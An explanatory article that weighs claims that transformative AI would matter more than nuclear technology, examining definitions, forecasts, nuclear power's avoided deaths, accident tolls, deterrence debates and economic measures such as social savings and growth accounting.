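# Would transformative AI matter more than nuclear energy? The arguments, the criteria and the forecasts

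## What does the claim compare?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or planning an experiment. Nuclear technology uses the energy and radiation that atomic nuclei release, and since the 1940s people have used it to make bombs, power stations, and medical and industrial tools. Comparisons between the two are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, using episodes such as the secrecy among physicists before the first atomic bomb and the failure of early plans for international control.

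Those works mostly deal with how governments might manage a dangerous technology. Some writers and forecasters make a separate claim, that advanced AI will matter far more to the world than nuclear technology has, perhaps ten times more. Both sides of that comparison are vague. "Advanced AI" refers to systems whose largest effects have yet to happen and may never happen, and "nuclear" can refer to nuclear power or nuclear weapons.

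### Transformative AI

AI on the scale that the claim requires is usually called "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry.

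Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky took to mean a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system could therefore be transformative without being AGI. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it can do little else. He thought that AGI would very probably, but not certainly, count as transformative. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, adopted the term for much the same reason, that it assumes little about what the systems themselves must be like.

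Karnofsky admitted that his wording left a great deal to judgement, and he added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives a transition of the required size. The second is that AI can perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of the world's wages. The third is that a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition itself. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs, for instance, requires only that AI be able to do the work, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

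The size of the change is easy to underrate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser found that most people misunderstood the definition at first, partly because business writers talk so freely of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, his *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. The chart also covers the period since nuclear bombs and reactors appeared, so it implies that nuclear technology has not been transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

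### Three meanings of "nuclear"

Nuclear power is the electricity and heat that reactors produce. Nuclear weapons are the bombs and warheads, together with the military strategies that developed around them. Nuclear technology includes both, as well as the uses of radiation in medicine and industry.

Nuclear power stations produce electricity, which coal, gas and water can also supply, while nuclear weapons changed what a war between great powers could mean. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) treat the weapons as a case of extreme impact on a narrow but important part of life. They add that few scholars regard either the weapons or the power stations as a general-purpose technology, one that starts with much room for improvement and comes to have many uses and knock-on effects across the economy. Electricity is the standard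 example, and many researchers expect AI to be another. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy often object to it because of this difference between AI and nuclear technology.

Writers use "nuclear energy" in different senses without saying so. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gives it as a familiar example of a technology that might threaten human existence, which describes nuclear weapons much better than power stations. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente also list "nuclear energy" among the turning points of the modern age, next to the steam engine, penicillin and the computer, but they describe a fairly clean source of electricity with safety and waste problems. Hatz uses the broadest meaning. Her "nuclear domain" includes the arms race and other Cold War dynamics, because she thinks nobody can understand the technology's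 development without them. This is reasonable in a study of governance, but a comparison of importance that used her definition would count a good part of twentieth-century politics as an effect of nuclear technology.

What people mean by "nuclear energy" also tends to determine which criterion they use. Comparisons with weapons are usually about danger, while comparisons with power stations are usually about economic output. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) also separates danger from economic effect, likening AI to nuclear technology for its risk of irreversible harm and to the industrial revolution for its effect on production and work.

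Whichever meaning one picks, the impact of a technology is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without it. A reactor's impact is therefore smaller than its output suggests, since other plants would have generated some of that electricity. The impact of nuclear weapons is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many large wars would have happened after 1945 without them. Most of their importance may also lie in a war that has not happened. Someone who says that AI will matter more than nuclear weapons should say whether the comparison includes that war.

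Credit can be hard to assign on the AI side as well. Karnofsky thought that extremely cheap, clean and scalable energy might also be transformative, and that fast progress in AI could bring it about sooner. If AI systems designed a much cheaper reactor, its electricity would count as an effect of both AI and nuclear power.

### Who makes the claim, and in what form

The mildest version of the claim is that AI will matter more than nuclear power. A stronger version is that AI will matter more than nuclear weapons, and the strongest is that it will matter ten times as much as one or the other. People who accept the first version may well reject the others.

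Elon Musk told an audience at the 2018 South by Southwest festival that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes," according to Entrepreneur's *7 Weird and Wild Things Elon Musk Said at SXSW*. He was comparing only danger, and a less dangerous technology can still change more lives. The three OpenAI founders expected superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than AGI, to be more powerful than any technology humanity has had to contend with, for good as well as for harm. But they thought the risks of the AI of 2023 were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

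The best-known source of the figure of ten is Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, who was comparing AGI with the industrial revolution, not with nuclear technology. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as putting AGI at "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", over a decade instead of a century. He made the same comparison in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. He uses the figure to convey scale, and neither account shows him deriving it from data. Taken literally, it would mean that AGI matters well over ten times as much as nuclear power, provided that the industrial revolution mattered more than nuclear power. The comparison also combines the amount of change and its pace, which people may want to weigh separately.

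Economists have made a more guarded version of the comparison with the industrial revolution. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement whose signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and in far less time (Forbes, 2026). Because the wording is "could", a person can sign the statement while thinking that outcome unlikely.

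Opponents of these comparisons object to different things. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), criticises attempts to equate AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack as resting on "a misleadingly simple analogy". Its full title compares the threat to nuclear winter instead, so it disputes the form of the harm more than its size. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the picture of AI as a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. But it also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and says that it does not mean to understate AI's impact, so its position is compatible with AI mattering more than nuclear power.

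### The trap in the definition

Karnofsky's first definition of transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Very few people would say that nuclear power has done that, so under this definition transformative AI would almost certainly matter more than nuclear power. People can agree on this without knowing anything about AI, because it follows from how the term is defined.

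The conditional form of the claim is that if transformative AI arrives, it will matter more than nuclear technology. The unconditional form is that AI will in fact matter more, which depends largely on whether transformative AI ever arrives. A reader can consistently accept the first and doubt the second. A writer can mislead readers by getting their agreement to the conditional form, which is easy to get, and then arguing as if they had accepted the unconditional one.

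The conditional form is only nearly true by definition, and stronger versions of it are less certain. The tenfold version follows from the definition only if the industrial revolution was ten times as important as nuclear technology, which is a question for historians. Nor does the definition imply that transformative AI would matter more than nuclear weapons if the comparison includes a possible nuclear war, because a transition as large as the industrial revolution need not outweigh the destruction of much of civilisation.

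The answer can also depend on how transformative AI is defined. Under Karnofsky's second definition, AI counts as transformative once it can do most of the jobs of 2016 at a similar cost, though laws or customers might still keep it out of many of them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected even looser definitions, including Allan Dafoe's from 2018, which covers advanced AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Nuclear weapons arguably brought such changes too, so an AI that met this definition might matter no more than they do.

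The law of total probability, a basic rule for combining the chances of separate cases, connects the two forms:

P(AI exceeds nuclear) = P(transformative AI) × P(exceeds, given transformative AI) + P(no transformative AI) × P(exceeds, given none)

Here P stands for "the probability of". "Exceeds" and "nuclear" must keep the same meaning throughout. The arrival of transformative AI also needs a deadline, because the probability that it arrives by 2040 differs from the probability that it arrives by 2100.

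Suppose, using invented figures, that transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by the chosen date. If it arrives, the chance that AI exceeds nuclear power is 95%, and if it does not, the chance is 50%. The overall chance that AI exceeds nuclear power is then (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.68, or 68%, whereas the figure conditional on transformative AI arriving is 95%.

Nearly half of that total comes from the case in which transformative AI never arrives. In that case, AI might still turn out to be about as important as electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity did not by itself match the industrial revolution, so AI on that scale would not meet Karnofsky's test for transformative AI. It could still be considerably more important than nuclear power, so a sceptic about superintelligence can be quite confident of the mildest version of the claim.

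If the comparison is with nuclear weapons instead of nuclear power, the 50% should probably be lower, because an AI of ordinary importance seems less likely to matter more than nuclear weapons. If it is 10% and the other figures stay the same, the total drops to 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44, or 44%. A dispute about when transformative AI will arrive also matters nearly twice as much to this comparison, since each ten-point cut in the chance of such AI takes 8.5 points off the total for weapons and 4.5 points off the total for nuclear power.

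There is no agreed figure for that chance. In 2016 Karnofsky put it at 10% or more within twenty years, while conceding that the question had many features of those that are nearly impossible to forecast. Muehlhauser later explained that the estimate included cases where AI had made the full effects more or less inevitable by 2036, even if they had not yet appeared. In 2026 Korinek, Jones and colleagues observed in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published estimates of AI's future effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude".

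Researchers often rely on the judgement of AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, instead of measurements. In some surveys, they rate AI on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's 1-to-10 scale of inventions' impact on society. A respondent who assumes that transformative AI is coming is rating how much it would matter if it arrived, so the comparison still has to account for the probability that it will.

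## How large has the impact of nuclear technology been?

Anyone who says AI will matter ten times as much as nuclear technology needs some idea of how much nuclear technology has mattered. The evidence about impact is much better for power stations than for weapons.

### How much of the world's energy comes from reactors

Reactors supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. The association represents the industry, but WISE (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports a similar share of 9.0% for 2024, down from a peak of 17.5% in 1996.

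Nuclear energy's share of the world's electricity has halved because electricity use has grown faster than nuclear output. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.) The International Energy Agency counted 2,850, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026).

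Nuclear power's share of all energy is much smaller than its share of electricity, because most transport and heating still runs on oil and gas. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) puts it at just over 4% of primary energy in 2019, where primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion. Even that figure is fairly generous, because it counts the fossil fuel that an ordinary power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which contains much more energy than the electricity itself.

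France has adopted nuclear power more fully than almost any other country. Our World in Data's *France's nuclear fleet gives it one of the world's lowest-carbon electricity grids* reports that reactors provide two-thirds of its electricity, and at the end of the 1980s the share was above 70%. Yet over 80% of the energy French consumers use, counting petrol and heating fuel as well as electricity, comes from other sources, according to BMK, the climate ministry of Austria, which opposes nuclear power. Germany has closed all its reactors. The two countries differ in how much carbon their power stations emit, but people use electricity for the same things in both.

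### The deaths and emissions that reactors avoided

The case for a large impact therefore depends on what reactors prevented. The best-known estimate, *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, 2013), compares history with a scenario in which fossil fuels produced all the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009.

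To decide which fossil fuel, they went through a list of 441 reactors. They replaced each one that ran at more than 65% of its capacity with coal, and each one that ran at 65% or less with gas, because coal plants typically run for more of the year than gas plants. Worldwide this came to about 95% coal and 5% gas. They then applied death rates from a 2007 study in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, which cover accidents and air pollution from mining the fuel through to disposing of the waste. In simplified form, the calculation is:

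deaths avoided = nuclear output × (coal share × coal death rate + gas share × gas death rate − nuclear death rate)

Coal power causes 28.7 deaths per terawatt-hour (77 in China), gas 2.8 and nuclear power 0.07. Each terawatt-hour of nuclear power therefore avoids about 27 deaths, nearly all from coal smoke. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power avoided 1.84 million deaths over the whole period and caused about 4,900.

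The central figure is uncertain because the death rates for fossil fuels could be about four times too high or four times too low. The number of deaths avoided could therefore be anywhere from roughly half a million to seven million. The estimate of greenhouse gas emissions avoided is firmer, at 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Fossil fuels emitted 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the same years, so without reactors the total would have been nearly 8% higher.

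All of this depends on what would have filled the gap. Kharecha and Hansen's own rates imply an output of about 66,000 terawatt-hours, from which it is easy to work out the alternatives:

| What replaces the reactors | Deaths avoided, 1971–2009 |
| --- | --- |
| 95% coal, 5% gas (Kharecha and Hansen) | 1.84 million |
| Half coal, half gas | about 1 million |
| All gas | about 180,000 |
| Wind, solar or lower consumption | close to zero |

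Kharecha and Hansen give good reasons for assuming that, without nuclear power, the electricity would have come from coal. Energy companies built most of the world's reactors before 1990, and the efficient gas plants that could have replaced them were not available until the early 1990s. Coal was cheap and plentiful, and coal plants are similar to nuclear plants in size and running hours.

In *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power"* (2013), Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues objected, among other things, that renewable energy and greater efficiency cut emissions more effectively than reactors do. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to Comment* (2013) that wind and sunshine vary too much to replace plants that run all day. This dispute is mainly about what to build next and has little bearing on the historical estimate,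 since renewable sources other than hydropower generated only 2% of the world's electricity even in the 2000s.

The historical assumption also leaves out oil, although France and Japan built many of their reactors to burn less of it after the price shocks of the 1970s. Including oil changes the result only modestly, because Our World in Data puts oil at 18 deaths per terawatt-hour and coal at 25. A more serious omission is the possibility that people might have used less electricity without reactors. If other sources would have replaced only two-thirds of the nuclear output, the number of deaths avoided drops by a third, to about 1.2 million.

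The estimate of 1.84 million could also be too low, and by a larger margin. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compared the *Lancet* rates with newer research on air pollution and concluded that fossil fuels may kill four to nine times as many people per unit of electricity as those rates suggest. Part of the difference comes from better evidence about how harmful smoke is, which applies everywhere. But part comes from dirty power stations in countries that had few reactors, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.84 million by nine. A fair estimate seems to be between one and several million lives saved, provided that coal was the main alternative.

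### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power has also caused deaths through accidents. Two workers died in the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, and 28 more workers and firemen died of radiation sickness within weeks. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* puts Chernobyl's confirmed total, including children who drank contaminated milk and later died of thyroid cancer, at under 100. It gives 300 to 500 as a best guess for the true total.

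Other estimates are far higher. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, expected up to 4,000 deaths (World Health Organization, *Chernobyl*, 2005). Cardis, Krewski and colleagues predict about 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) by 2065 (*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a 2018 briefing on research from 2006). Gronlund considers 27,000 reasonable for the whole world (*How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, 2011), and Fairlie has estimated 40,000 over fifty years.

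Much of the disagreement comes from counting different populations. The Forum's estimate of 4,000 covers some 600,000 people who received the highest doses: emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected districts. An earlier estimate of 9,000 covers about six million people in the contaminated parts of the three countries, and the estimate of 16,000 covers 570 million people across Europe. These figures are compatible because the larger populations include the smaller ones.

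The rest of the disagreement is about very small doses. The average European received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl over twenty years, compared with about 20 from natural sources such as cosmic rays. (Millisieverts measure radiation dose, adjusted for how much harm each type of radiation does.) The higher estimates are based on the linear no-threshold model, in which risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. A tiny risk to each of 570 million people then adds up to thousands of deaths. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed this model, while the UN's scientific committee on radiation does not expect the accident to harm the health of the general public.

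Ritchie is somewhat reassured by a study that found cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher nearer the plant, and she suggests that doses below some level may be harmless. This is weak evidence. Cardis and colleagues calculate that the extra deaths in Europe would make up about 0.01% of all cancer deaths, far too few to show up in national statistics. We would therefore expect to see no increase whether the true number of extra deaths is 500 or 16,000, and researchers will probably never be able to settle the matter using cancer registers.

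A tsunami disabled the reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, in March 2011. The government has attributed one death to radiation and another 2,313 to the stress and disruption of the evacuation, though the evacuation's effects are hard to separate from the tsunami's. More than 160,000 people left their homes. At Chernobyl the authorities moved about 350,000, and the Forum called the damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem. Kharecha and Hansen count deaths, so their comparison leaves out this suffering.

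Even a Chernobyl death toll of 60,000, about the highest estimate in the literature, would be only 3% of the deaths that Kharecha and Hansen think reactors prevented. Nuclear power's overall record therefore depends much less on Chernobyl's toll than on whether coal or gas would have been used instead.

### Medicine and industry

Hospitals perform around 40 million nuclear medicine procedures a year, mostly scans in which a doctor injects a short-lived radioactive substance and a camera follows it through the body. The most common of these substances, technetium-99m, comes mainly from reactors. Several million cancer patients a year receive radiotherapy. Industry uses radiation to sterilise syringes and surgical gloves, find cracks in welds and measure the thickness of sheet metal, and government programmes have used it to sterilise insect pests so that they die out. These uses may well have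 saved more lives than nuclear power, but there is no standard estimate to compare with Kharecha and Hansen's. It is also unclear how much credit nuclear technology deserves, because X-rays date from 1895, well before anyone split an atom, and most radiotherapy machines in rich countries now run on electricity and need no radioactive material.

### What nuclear weapons have done and cost

The two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the lower figure to American surveys in the 1940s and the higher one to a largely Japanese reassessment in the 1970s. Conventional bombs had already killed around 100,000 people in a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945. Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet Union's entry into the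 war did more to make Japan surrender, so nobody can say with confidence how many people would have died in a longer war.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but making and testing them has also killed people. A 1957 explosion at Kyshtym, a Soviet site that produced plutonium for bombs, killed about 200 people, according to the estimate Our World in Data cites. Fallout from open-air tests reached almost everyone on Earth. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns for abolition, estimated that the fallout would eventually cause 2.4 million cancer deaths. That figure should be treated with the same caution as the high estimates for Chernobyl, because it relies on the same assumption about tiny doses.

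The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 on missiles or at bomber bases. Russia and the United States own almost 86% of the total, which is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

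In *Atomic Audit* (1998), the fullest estimate of the cost, Stephen Schwartz and colleagues found that the United States alone spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, or roughly twice that in today's money. Only about 7% of this paid for the warheads, and far more went on the bombers, missiles and submarines to carry them. The net cost of the bomb was lower, since in the 1950s the American government chose nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than the huge army it would otherwise have wanted in Europe.

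### Did the bomb prevent a third world war?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, and no war since 1945 has come near the scale of the two world wars. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this "the long peace" in a 1986 essay. If nuclear weapons caused this peace, their benefits are enormous, because the Second World War killed at least 60 million people.

The argument that nuclear weapons have prevented wars is that they leave leaders less room to miscalculate. Leaders who start a conventional war can hope to win it with bearable losses, as several governments did in 1914. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that this hope disappears once both sides have warheads that would survive a surprise attack. Even the side that is winning on the battlefield could then lose its cities within hours,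 and even a leader with poor judgement can see that. The behaviour of governments fits this account fairly well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions despite strong political reasons to refuse. When India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, India kept its troops on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. But Kargil also counts against the theory, because two nuclear powers did go to war.

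The political scientist John Mueller rejected Waltz's view in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He argued that the victors of 1945 were mostly content with what they had, that Soviet leaders preferred to spread communism by supporting revolutions, and that everyone remembered the last war and would have been deterred from repeating it even without the bomb. Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, but Mueller answers that almost nobody except Hitler wanted the Second. Robert Jervis raised a different objection, that a conventional war, however terrible, can still leave a winner, whereas an all-out nuclear war would destroy both sides. This difference seems real, and Mueller's argument does not refute it.

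Trade is a poor explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other, since they bought very little from each other. It may better explain peace between France and Germany, or between the United States and China today, although Britain and Germany were close trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Norms against conquest have grown stronger since 1945, but governments still break them, as Russia did in Ukraine. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) describes a norm against using nuclear weapons. This norm helps explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam, where its enemy could not have retaliated in kind, but not why the great powers have avoided fighting each other with conventional weapons.

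Luck may also explain much of the long peace. Large wars are rare and irregular, so several decades can pass without one by chance. The statistician Aaron Clauset tested this in 2018 with records of wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from an ordinary lull.

Luck may also have mattered because nuclear weapons created new ways for a war to begin. In October 1962 a Soviet submarine officer, Vasily Arkhipov, is said to have talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If events like these could easily have ended differently, the bomb may have made deliberate war less likely while exposing the world to the risk of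 a much worse accident. The good outcome so far would then be weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

Statistical work has not resolved the dispute either. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear states were far less likely than other pairs of countries to go to war with each other. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller revisited the question in 2015 with methods they considered more appropriate, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. There are few pairs of nuclear states and hardly any wars between them, so small differences in method can change the result.

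Nuclear weapons probably made leaders more careful, because the incentive for caution is clear and the record of crises is consistent with it. We don't know how much they lowered the chance of a great war, or whether that outweighed the risk of an accidental one. The odds of a future nuclear war are a separate question.

### Why one figure for "nuclear impact" misleads

Other plants can supply the same electricity, so the benefit of nuclear power is its advantage over them. Using it instead of coal saves a great many lives but changes little about how people live. Early enthusiasts expected far more, and the cost of building reactors is one reason they were disappointed.

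Nuclear weapons have no such substitute. No other weapon lets a country that is losing a war destroy the winner's cities within the hour, and governments have reorganised their foreign policies around that fact. The United States promised to defend its allies with its own warheads, and most countries signed a treaty giving up the right to build any. During the war in Ukraine, Western governments have held back from sending troops partly because Russia is a nuclear power. These are effects of the bomb whether or not deterrence kept the peace.

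Adding the effects of nuclear power and nuclear weapons together produces a number with very little meaning. If nuclear weapons prevented a war as deadly as the Second World War, they saved at least 60 million lives, more than thirty times Kharecha and Hansen's estimate for reactors. Even a one-in-thirty chance that they prevented such a war would amount to about two million expected lives saved, slightly more than the whole estimated benefit of nuclear power up to 2009. A combined total would therefore mostly reflect a guess about deterrence, and including the risk of an accidental war could make it negative.

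Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are linked, since a reactor can supply the plutonium for a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. But the two set very different standards for AI. Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, so by this crude measure, AI would have to matter about as much as 90% of the electricity supply to matter ten times as much as nuclear power. There is no comparable quantity to multiply by ten for nuclear weapons.

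## By what criteria can two technologies be compared?

A technology's share of the electricity supply is a crude measure of its importance, because it doesn't account for what people would have used instead. Economists and historians have developed better measures. The ranking of nuclear power, nuclear weapons and AI depends on which measure is used, and some measures suit one of the three much better than the others.

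### Social savings

Historians used to take it for granted that railways had made the modern American economy, since they ran everywhere and carried so much. In 1962 the economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out that this does not follow. If trains had been just as good as canal boats and only slightly cheaper, they would still have taken most of the traffic, and the country would have been barely richer for it. Fogel asked instead how much more it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without railways. He called the difference the "social saving". Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the general formula:

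social saving = (cost per unit by the next best method − cost per unit with the new technology) × quantity used with the new technology

Economists usually express the result as a share of national income. The cost of the next best method is hard to estimate, because by then hardly anyone uses it on that scale. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, American railways would have saved over a third of national income. With canals available as well, Fogel put the saving on all freight at no more than 4.7%. He thought even this was too high, since people would have dug more canals without railways, and he planned 5,000 miles of them, checking the gradients along each route. Albert Fishlow used the same method for the same year and got about double Fogel's total.

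The quantity of nuclear electricity is well known, at about 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025. Costs vary a great deal between countries and between old and new plants, so the figures used here are only illustrative. Suppose that a megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours) costs $70 from a reactor and $90 from the plant that would replace it. The social saving is then $20 × 2.7 billion, or $54 billion a year. That is about 0.05% of world output, taken here as $115 trillion.

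The costs can include harm that nobody pays for. Leunig counts the time railways saved leisure travellers, although it never appears in national income, and we can count deaths and emissions in the same way. On Kharecha and Hansen's figures, replacing a terawatt-hour of nuclear power mostly with coal causes about 27 deaths and releases about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If we value a life at $2 million and a tonne of carbon dioxide at $50, which are also illustrative figures, this harm adds about $100 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of the replacement power.

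| What replaces the reactors | Extra cost per megawatt-hour | Social saving per year | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plant that is $10 cheaper | −$10 | −$27 billion | −0.02% |
| A plant that is $20 dearer | $20 | $54 billion | 0.05% |
| Mostly coal, counting deaths and carbon | $120 | $324 billion | 0.28% |

Fogel's 4.7% is about seventeen times the last of these figures, but this does not show that railways mattered seventeen times as much as reactors. Leunig warns against comparing separate studies like this. One historian found that toll roads saved Britain at least 1.65% of national income in 1815, and another found that steam engines saved about 0.2% in 1800. Taken literally, these figures make toll roads eight times as important as steam. But Britain had very few steam engines in 1800, and a study of a later year would have given a much larger figure. Comparing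 AI in 2050 with nuclear power in 1970 could give a ratio of ten, or a tenth, for the same reason.

The formula also exaggerates the benefit of large price falls, which is a much bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. It applies the full price fall to everything people now buy, including things they would not have bought at the old price. For example, a firm that spends $100 a year on translation whatever the price would order one document at $100 or a hundred at $1. For that price fall, the formula gives a social saving of $99 × 100 = $9,900, which is absurd for a firm that only ever spent $100 a year. Consumer surplus, the standard measure of benefit in economics, values each document at no more than the firm would have paid for it, and gives a gain of about $460.

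In this example the social saving is more than twenty times too high. For nuclear power the two measures nearly agree, because electricity from a reactor costs roughly as much as electricity from other plants. An analyst who used the social saving for AI could therefore conclude that AI matters ten times as much as nuclear power even if the true benefits were the same.

Social saving can also understate a technology's benefit. Paul David objected that cheap transport lets other industries grow large enough to cut their own costs, and he thought the full benefit might be ten times the social saving. He gave no examples, but Leunig cites the American retailer Sears, whose catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897. The company could not have sold on that scale by canal boat. The formula also leaves out changes in the structure of an economy, such as the move from farms to factories. Both omissions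 probably matter more for AI than for reactors, because a new source of electricity gives other firms little reason to reorganise.

Nuclear weapons have no social saving that anyone could calculate, because the formula needs an alternative that does the same job.

### Contribution to economic growth

A social saving describes a single year. Growth accounting divides the growth of an economy among its causes over a longer period, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used it to work out how much steam added to output per worker in Britain between 1760 and 1910. Steam raised output per worker partly because workers had more engines to help them, and partly because the engines themselves improved. In simplified form:

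contribution = (income from the equipment as a share of national income × growth in equipment per worker) + gain from the technology's own falling costs

Between 1850 and 1870, for example, income from owning steam engines was 1.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Falling costs added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26, for a total of 0.38. Over those twenty years, which were steam's best period, this made the average worker about 8% more productive.

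From 1760 to 1800, steam's contribution was only 0.01 percentage points a year. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but early engines burned so much coal that water wheels remained competitive, and steam supplied no more power than water until 1830. The journal version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak of steam's contribution to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Measured in 1800, steam would have seemed unimportant, so a small contribution from AI in its early years would be weak evidence about its eventual importance.

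Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's peak contribution. Crafts does not conclude that computers mattered more. A technology that adds less each year can add more in total if it does so for longer, and American statisticians also widened the gap by adjusting for improvements in the quality of computers.

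By a rough calculation, all the world's nuclear electricity would sell for about $190 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, or 0.16% of world output. Even if reactor owners kept all of it and the number of reactors per worker doubled within ten years, the extra reactors would add only about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth, the same as steam added in the eighteenth century. The figure for France in the 1980s would be several times higher, but any source of energy can add only a limited amount in this way because it accounts for a small share of spending.

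Nuclear power might still peak late, as steam did, but the signs are not encouraging. Steam was overtaking water power seventy years after Watt's patent. Nuclear power has now had about as long since its first stations opened in the 1950s, and its share of the world's electricity is about half what it was in 1996.

Growth accounting does not show how much slower growth would have been without a technology. If nobody had built steam engines, people would have invested the money in something else. Growth accounting therefore gives a larger estimate of a new technology's contribution than the social savings method does. It is nearly useless for nuclear weapons, because national accounts record what the government paid for a warhead but not any wars it prevented.

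### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in 1995 that a few general-purpose technologies drive long periods of growth. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) draws on this work and later research for three tests of such a technology: continual improvement, many different uses in many industries, and strong links with other inventions. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, so they fail the second test. Electric motors show why links with other inventions matter. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engine with a motor gained very little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the factory.

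These tests need historical evidence and a good deal of judgement, since nobody has set how many uses are enough. Nuclear power fairly clearly fails the test of many uses, because reactors mostly make electricity. Ding and Dafoe call nuclear power "dual-use", meaning that it has civilian and military applications, and say that the military ones amounted to nuclear weapons. They overlook the reactors that drive submarines and aircraft carriers, but these add too few uses to make nuclear power a general-purpose technology.

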